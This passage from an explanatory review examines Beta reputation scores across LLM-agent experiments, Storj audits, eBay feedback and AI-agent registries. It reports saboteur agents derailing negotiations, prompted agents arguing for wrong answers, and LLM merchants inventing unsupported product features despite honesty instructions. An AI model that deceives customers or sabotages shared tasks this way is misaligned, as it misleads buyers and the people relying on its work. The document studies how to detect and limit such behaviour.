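| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% |

Without guidance, none of the three scoring methods raised agreement by a statistically significant amount for either model. With guidance, Grok's agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores, under both the Beta and the free-form method. Gemini detected the saboteur most accurately with free-form scoring, but its agreement rose by at most 16 points.

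The agents' private notes help explain this. In most failed games, one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest party could have accepted. That agent had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Gemini ignored its trust scores or set them aside in 74% to 94% of these votes, and Grok did so in 10% to 16%.

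Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as

gap = highest agreement rate possible with the same scores − actual agreement rate

The highest rate is the best that the same model could achieve under any instruction about how to use its scores. Researchers can't try every instruction, but the best one must do at least as well as any they have tried, so each trial gives a lower bound on the gap. They took the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and replayed them to guided Grok agents. With one hard bargainer and the Beta method, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Better use of the same scores would have avoided about 47% of the failed negotiations.

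The bound was 28.0 points for the rubric and 16.5 for free-form scoring. With two hard bargainers, the bound was between 3.5 and 8.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Guidance revealed no gap for Gemini, though a different instruction might reveal one.

Trust accounted for only part of the 30.5-point gain. When Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents a fixed score of 0.5 for everyone, agreement in the same setting was 49.0%, and with random scores it was 55.5%. Informative scores added 17.0 points over fixed scores and 10.5 over random ones. Much of the rest probably came from the guidance itself, which includes a reminder that a deal survives only one rejection.

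These models are all cheap, fast versions, and the saboteur worked alone. A stronger model might work out how to use the scores without being told, but a stronger saboteur might be harder to detect. When the two main models faced each other's saboteurs under free-form scoring, agents detected Gemini saboteurs in at least 96.6% of assessments and Grok saboteurs in 89.2% to 96.0%.

### Filtering out misleading advice

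Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, also ran experiments with real models. In their system, RAPS, several agents answer a question together by passing messages. Each agent has a watchdog, another instance of the same model, which labels every message it receives as good or bad. The labels update a Beta record of the sender, and the agent sends less work to senders with poor records.

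Agents can also ask witnesses and, as in Buchegger and Le Boudec's system, keep a separate record of each witness's honesty. To test a report, RAPS divides the difference between the witness's and the trustor's expected success rates by the combined spread of the two Beta distributions:

|E(witness) − E(trustor)| / √(variance(witness) + variance(trustor))

Suppose the trustor has seen eight successes and two failures. A witness that reports a single failure has an E of 1/3, and the formula gives 1.6. A witness that reports nine successes and nineteen failures has the same E, but the formula gives 2.8. If the limit is 2, the trustor accepts the first report and rejects the second. This avoids blaming a witness for one unlucky deal, but it also means the trustor rejects the warning backed by more evidence, unless it already trusts the witness.

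Li and colleagues tested RAPS on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, adding agents whose prompts told them to argue for wrong answers.

| Truthful and adversarial agents | Accuracy with reputation | Accuracy without reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 and 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
| 3 and 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 and 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 and 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

The improvement is large, but the Beta score may not account for most of it. One copy of the model working alone gets 81.7% on this test, so the watchdog can often recognise a wrong answer without any record of the sender. The version without reputation lacks both the watchdog and the Beta records. A fairer comparison would keep the watchdog, discard the messages it labels bad, and store no history.

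The watchdog is also prone to the same mistakes as the agents it judges. When it makes the same mistake as the sender, it records a success, and witnesses built on the same model tend to confirm that record.

### Merchants that invent product features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the trustees are four real models acting as merchants: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They write listings for products from real catalogues, and a simulator supplies the complaints. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure had no support in the product's record.

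The platform can't check the claims, so it relies on complaints, including some from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. A Beta score counts these mistakes as failures. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, an honest seller's score settles near 0.95 and never reaches the top. In the experiment, honest sellers kept 96% of their sales under the Beta score. Yang and colleagues instead propose the penalty

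penalty = c · (1 + k·R) · max(0, D − τ)

where R is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, D the complaint rate, τ a tolerated level of complaints and c the overall severity. With τ at 0.075, honest sellers paid no penalty and kept all their sales. The factor k, about 3.6, makes penalties harsher for well-rated sellers, because the simulator assumes that buyers scrutinise these sellers less and so complain less often.

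This rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. But its designers derived τ and k from the same assumptions about complaints that they built into the simulator, so its advantage might be smaller in a real market. The Beta score did about as well at limiting harm from merchants that tried to exploit the tolerance.

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants invented. They did not seem to notice how a bad reputation hurt them, although game theory assumes that agents do. Their behaviour changed when the program followed a fall in their score with a short prompt to reconsider what might have caused it, without mentioning honesty. When the program also kept the lesson in the merchant's memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 for the two closed ones.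 Explaining in every round that invention hurts reputation and sales was much less effective and left the share near 50%.

### A knowledge base run by simulated agents

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a way for AI agents to decide together which entries to accept into a shared knowledge base. He tested it on 100 programmed agents and ran no language models. Each agent's vote has the weight

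weight = γ · E + (1 − γ) · t

where E is the agent's Beta score and t comes from EigenTrust, a method that measures trust across a whole network. EigenTrust counts an agent as trustworthy if trustworthy agents trust it, and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

The two parts are on different scales. The values of t sum to 1 over all agents, so they average 0.01 in a community of 100, while E is usually above 0.5 for a good agent. With γ = 0.5, an agent with an E of 0.75 and an average t has a weight of 0.38, and doubling its t raises the weight only to 0.385. The network-wide measure adds almost nothing to the weight unless the designer rescales t.

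Johnson compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good when 40% of agents were honest (moderate adversity) and when 25% were (high adversity).

| Version | Moderate adversity | High adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| No reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Votes visible to other voters | 74.4% | 72.1% |
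| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation helped more when fewer agents were honest, but hiding votes until everyone had voted helped even more. That result depends on Johnson's choice to program a tenth of the agents to copy the most reputable voter. Real models may copy each other more or less than this.

The program counts an agent's vote as a success if it agrees with the weighted majority, except in a random 15% of cases, where it reverses the result. Agents in a correct minority therefore usually lose reputation. Johnson acknowledges that his argument for the system is circular because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the voting weight. If most voters run on the same model and share its errors, they will earn higher Beta scores for making those errors.

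He also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, in which human users of X rate notes that add context to posts. His system matched the final decision in 98.9% of cases, while a simple majority vote matched it in 99.1%. His system did slightly better than the majority vote on notes with 5 to 15 ratings and worse on those with over 200, so weighting voters by reputation seems to help mainly when there are few of them.

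### Only the mean reaches most agents

Sarker and colleagues' program stores the evidence about each party but shows the agents only the mean, so the agents can't tell a party with no record from one with an evenly mixed record. The saboteur's average Beta score was between 0.42 and 0.51, much like the score of a party with no record. Running the same negotiations with the uncertainty mass u in the prompt would show whether models can use it.

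Johnson's voting weights also use the mean, although agents with too few interactions get only the minimum weight. He lets both parameters of the Beta distribution shrink while an agent is inactive, so 9 and 3 become about 3.3 and 1.1 after 100 rounds. He says this forces agents to keep participating to keep their influence. But the mean stays at 0.75, so the Beta part of the voting weight doesn't change. Li and colleagues use uncertainty more, through the variances in their test of witnesses. None of these three systems shows an agent the masses b, d and u.

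In related work on combining evidence, *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses Dempster-Shafer methods to merge a model's evidence with that of selected peers in a debate. *GSAR* (2026), a system for detecting unsupported claims, computes a single number instead of using full Dempster-Shafer combination. It does so because the outputs of tools used in the same investigation are not independent. The same objection applies to witnesses that share a model and repeat its errors.

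*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles both problems more carefully. It gives each agent a range of possible reliabilities, following Walley's imprecise probabilities, and its system model includes a factor for failures with a common cause. It concludes that adding agents makes a claim about reliability easier to defend but doesn't automatically make the system more reliable. The method relies on an external check that determines the right answer. Negotiations and product listings rarely have such a check.

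## What records from deployed systems show

There is very little field evidence on the Beta score itself, and none of the deployed systems below decides whom to trust by converting counts into b, d and u. The fullest public record of a Beta score in daily use comes from the file-storage company Storj, and researchers have also tried one on wireless sensors. Far more data exists on the reports of success and failure that a Beta score would take as input. Most of it comes from eBay and new public registries of AI agents, which summarise the reports in other ways. Openfabric, an AI platform, documents a Beta score with a forgetting factor, but a published formula doesn't show how well the score works in use.

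### A storage network that tests its members

Storj keeps customers' files in encrypted fragments on computers that belong to other people. *Lessons Learned from Building a Global Decentralized Storage Network* (Willoughby, 2022) describes thousands of shared hard drives. Each computer, called a node, is a trustee. The trustor is a Storj server that regularly audits the node by requesting a piece of data and checking it. The server observes successes and failures directly, so it needs no reports from witnesses.

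Storj's design note *Reputation scoring* takes its model from Jøsang and Ismail. In code from Storj (2022), the forgetting factor λ shrinks the counts of successes and failures at every audit. The score is the success count divided by the sum of the two. A new node originally started with one success and no failures, so its score began at 1 instead of 0.5. Storj removes a node whose score falls below a cut-off.

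In *Score calculation correct?*, Sasha complained that Storj had paused a node that had passed 11,891 of its 11,906 audits (99.87%). The node's score was 0.599, just below the cut-off of 0.6. Its two stored counts were 11.97 and 8.03, which add up to 20, the maximum total when λ is 0.95. Ten failures in a row reduce a perfect score to 0.95¹⁰, which matches the node's score to more than ten decimal places. The node had therefore almost certainly failed its last ten audits, and its other five failures were too old to affect the score.

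A Storj representative replied that the system was working as designed, because the network must find bad nodes quickly to rebuild lost data in time. That makes sense if the node's disk has just died, since thousands of earlier successes then don't help predict the next audit. But a loose cable could also cause ten failures in a row. The Beta model treats audits as independent, although a machine's failures tend to come in runs. The score also doesn't show whether a fault is brief or the damage is lasting.

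Storj later reconsidered its settings. In *Tuning audit scoring*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer treated losing 2% of a node's data as acceptable and 4% as too much, and simulated how often Storj would remove nodes with each level of loss within 10,000 audits. A node operator replied with simulations of slower forgetting and a higher cut-off. The last column of the table gives how many consecutive failures would remove a node with a perfect score.

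| λ and cut-off | Removed at 2% loss | Removed at 4% loss | Removed at 5% loss | Failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.6 (original) | 1.6% | at most 4.3% | 4.3% | 10 |
| 0.987 and 0.89 | 0% | 25% | 80% | 9 |
| 0.999 and 0.96 | 0% | 99.8% | 100% | 41 |

With the original settings, Storj would have removed a few good nodes and kept nearly all the bad ones. The third combination, which the developer accepted in *Tuning audit scoring*, separates them almost perfectly. It retains evidence worth up to 1,000 audits and starts each node with 1,000 successes, so early bad luck does little harm. In *satellite/reputation*, Cannon (2022) records the change to λ and the starting count on 17 August and explains that the old calculation was too likely to disqualify nodes unfairly. Six days later, Storj disqualified a node with an audit score of 95.69%, just under the new cut-off, as its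 operator reported in *Your Storage Node on the us-central-1 satellite has been disqualified*.

Slower forgetting helped less with temporary faults. The operator who had proposed it posted a log showing nine audits in just over ten minutes. At that rate, a node with a frozen disk would use up an allowance of 41 failures in less than an hour, while a new node may wait weeks for that many audits. Storj applies forgetting per audit rather than per unit of time, so the same λ gives the owner of a busy node much less time to repair a fault.

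The removal rates in the table come from simulated nodes that fail at random. Measuring how often Storj removes nodes that have lost no data would require real audit histories and a later check of the nodes' data. An operator asked for such histories, but according to a reply in *Tuning audit scoring*, Storj did not save them in a form it could share.

### Sensors that judge their neighbours

Wireless sensors pass each other readings and messages, and a faulty or hostile device can send bad data even if it holds the right cryptographic keys. *Reputation-Based Frameworks for High Integrity Sensor Networks* therefore proposes that each sensor also track its neighbours' reputations using the Beta distribution, and discount what other devices report about them.

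The developers tested the framework on a small laboratory network of Mica2 devices, in the Avrora simulator, and on real readings from sensors in James Reserve, a nature reserve in California. They also made it available as a service on two operating systems for such devices. The laboratory test shows that the method can run on very small computers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the scores would protect a large network over months of use.

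A sensor can often observe a neighbour's failure directly, for example when the neighbour doesn't forward a message, and a Beta score seems well suited to these cases. But a sensor can only check a temperature reading by comparing it with others nearby, so an accurate sensor in the sun might be recorded as failing because all its neighbours are in the shade.

### How buyers report on eBay

eBay users choose whether to report an outcome. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust among strangers in internet transactions*, examined a large set of eBay records from 1999. Users left feedback more than half the time, although they had little to gain from doing so, and the feedback was almost always positive. A Harvard Magazine article on Zeckhauser's research reports that 1% of buyers' responses were negative.

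Resnick and Zeckhauser also found a high correlation between what buyers and sellers wrote about each other, which they interpret as a sign that users return favours and retaliate. Some of the correlation could arise because a deal that goes badly may leave both sides unhappy. But Saeedi found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after eBay changed its rules to stop sellers from retaliating against buyers who had rated them badly, so fear of retaliation had probably been protecting bad sellers.

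Despite these problems, a seller's record did predict future performance. However, eBay's net feedback score, which subtracts negative reports from positive ones, was far from the best predictor. A seller with 1,000 positive and 50 negative reports has a net score of 950, while one with 200 positive and no negative reports has a net score of 200. The Beta score ranks the second seller higher, at 0.995 compared with 0.952 for the first.

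Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good record is worth to a seller. An established dealer offered matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one under his usual name and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. According to Harvard Magazine, the dealer sold 63% of the lots (124) under his usual name and 56% (111) under the new ones, at a median price of $14.99. These figures imply about 200 pairs and a premium of roughly $1.20 per sale.

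This is good evidence that buyers respond to a record, because the same dealer supplied all the cards. It also measures the reward that game theory relies on to keep sellers honest, though it doesn't test whether the record is accurate. A seller who takes the money and sends nothing gains at most the price of one lot, which equals the premium on about twelve honest sales. If one fraud destroyed the premium, a seller with hundreds of sales ahead would lose by cheating, but one about to leave the market would not.

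### What missing reports do to the masses

Buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one, as Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, point out. The Beta score assumes that the reports are a fair sample of the deals. Suppose that a seller completes 100 deals, of which 10 fail, and that all the satisfied buyers report but only two of the dissatisfied ones do. The system records 90 successes and two failures:

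b = 90/94 = 0.957, d = 2/94 = 0.021 and u = 2/94 = 0.021

With all ten failures on record, disbelief would be 0.098. The missing reports cut it by almost four-fifths but leave uncertainty nearly unchanged. E is 0.968, and the Beta distribution gives a probability of about 0.4% that the success rate is 90%, its true value, or lower. A buyer who would gain 5 from a good deal and lose 95 on a bad one needs a success rate of 0.95 to break even. This buyer would accept the seller because E is above 0.95, and would lose 5 per deal on average.

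More deals make the problem worse. After 10,000 deals with the same pattern of reporting, E is 0.978 and u is 0.0002. In general, if the true success rate is p and buyers report a share g of successes and a share h of failures, E approaches

p·g / [p·g + (1 − p)·h]

Silence does no lasting harm to the estimate when g and h are equal, because it then only slows learning.

The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed also counting buyers who leave no feedback. Chicago Booth explains their measure, the "effective percent positive", with two sellers who each have 99 positive comments and one negative. One made 120 sales and the other 150. Both have a 99% positive rating and would have a Beta score of 0.980. The measure divides positive comments by total sales, which gives 82.5% for the first seller and 66% for the second.

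This measure can help rank sellers, but it isn't an estimate of their success rate, because many silent buyers are satisfied. A system with belief masses could leave the silent deals undecided. The table applies each method to the seller with ten failures in 100 deals. In the last three rows, only half of the 90 satisfied buyers and two of the ten dissatisfied ones report.

| Evidence used | b | d | u | E |
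|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 outcomes | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.892 |
| 90 successes and 2 failures reported | 0.957 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.968 |
| 45 successes and 2 failures reported | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.939 |
| The same, with silence as failure | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.020 | 0.451 |
| The same, with silence undecided | 0.441 | 0.020 | 0.539 | 0.711 |

In the last row, the range from b to b + u runs from 0.441 to 0.980. It is wide, but it contains the seller's actual share of successes however the silent deals turned out. Computing the range requires the total number of deals, which eBay has.

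A better remedy is to model how buyers decide whether to report. Hui and colleagues did this with a survey and eBay data, and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Biased ratings can therefore still be informative to a trustor who knows how they are biased, but the standard Beta score has no input for that knowledge.

### What the AI agent registries specify

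ERC-8004, the proposed standard for registries of AI agents on blockchains, changed before its launch. In the first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback, and other software was expected to compute any scores. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the authorisation, set a scoring scale from 0 to 100 and added a function that averages the scores. It also warned that fake identities could still inflate them.

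The deployed contracts have neither the authorisation nor the fixed scale. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate it, using any positive or negative number up to 10³⁸ and labels of their own choice. The contract stores no overall score. On request, it returns the plain mean of the selected records, without using a Beta distribution or belief masses.

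### How people use the registries

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
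| Average records per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Records with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with only flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of these records could be used as counts of successes and failures. Some contain an agent's revenue and others a yes-or-no check, and even those labelled "review" mix scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 100. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, computes its own score from values between 0 and 100 that carry an approved label. This gives the values a common scale but doesn't show that a deal took place. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer gives an agent 80 and comments only that its makers' way of standardising agent interactions will change the industry. Converting the 80 into 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of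 a failure would invent evidence about a deal that may never have happened.

On Base, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there usually receive, and only 6.2% had. Some of the others could have used free services, but probably not most of them.

A Beta score would limit the effect of a single extreme rating, which can distort a plain mean. The most-rated agent has 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to 0. In a Beta system that counts each report as one unit, a failure after 1,552 successes lowers E only from 0.9994 to 0.9987. The uncertainty mass u would also show when an agent has few records, since an agent with two reports has a u of 0.5. Neither feature protects against one reviewer submitting many ratings. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and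 if a Beta system counted each rating in full, that account alone would bring u below 0.002. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real interaction.

The figures on coordinated reviewers are less certain than the others. Xiong and colleagues flag reviewers whose accounts were originally funded from the same source, but unrelated customers of one exchange could share such a source. *AgentValve* more cautiously calls the flagged groups candidates. Flagged feedback didn't always inflate scores. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, it raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

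Manipulating scores is cheap compared with the payments agents receive, though those payments are still small. A feedback record on Base costs a median of $0.0027, while the median agent there had received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it. They did not measure whether false scores had led anyone to lose money.

The standard also allows independent checks of an agent's work, which would be better evidence than unsupported ratings. In April, *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) described this part of the standard as not yet meaningfully populated, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it by mid-May. ERC-8183, a companion proposal from February 2026, could help more. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, the client pays in advance, and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives the money or the client gets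 it back. Each decision would record a success or a failure even if the client never left feedback, but the record would be only as reliable as the evaluator.
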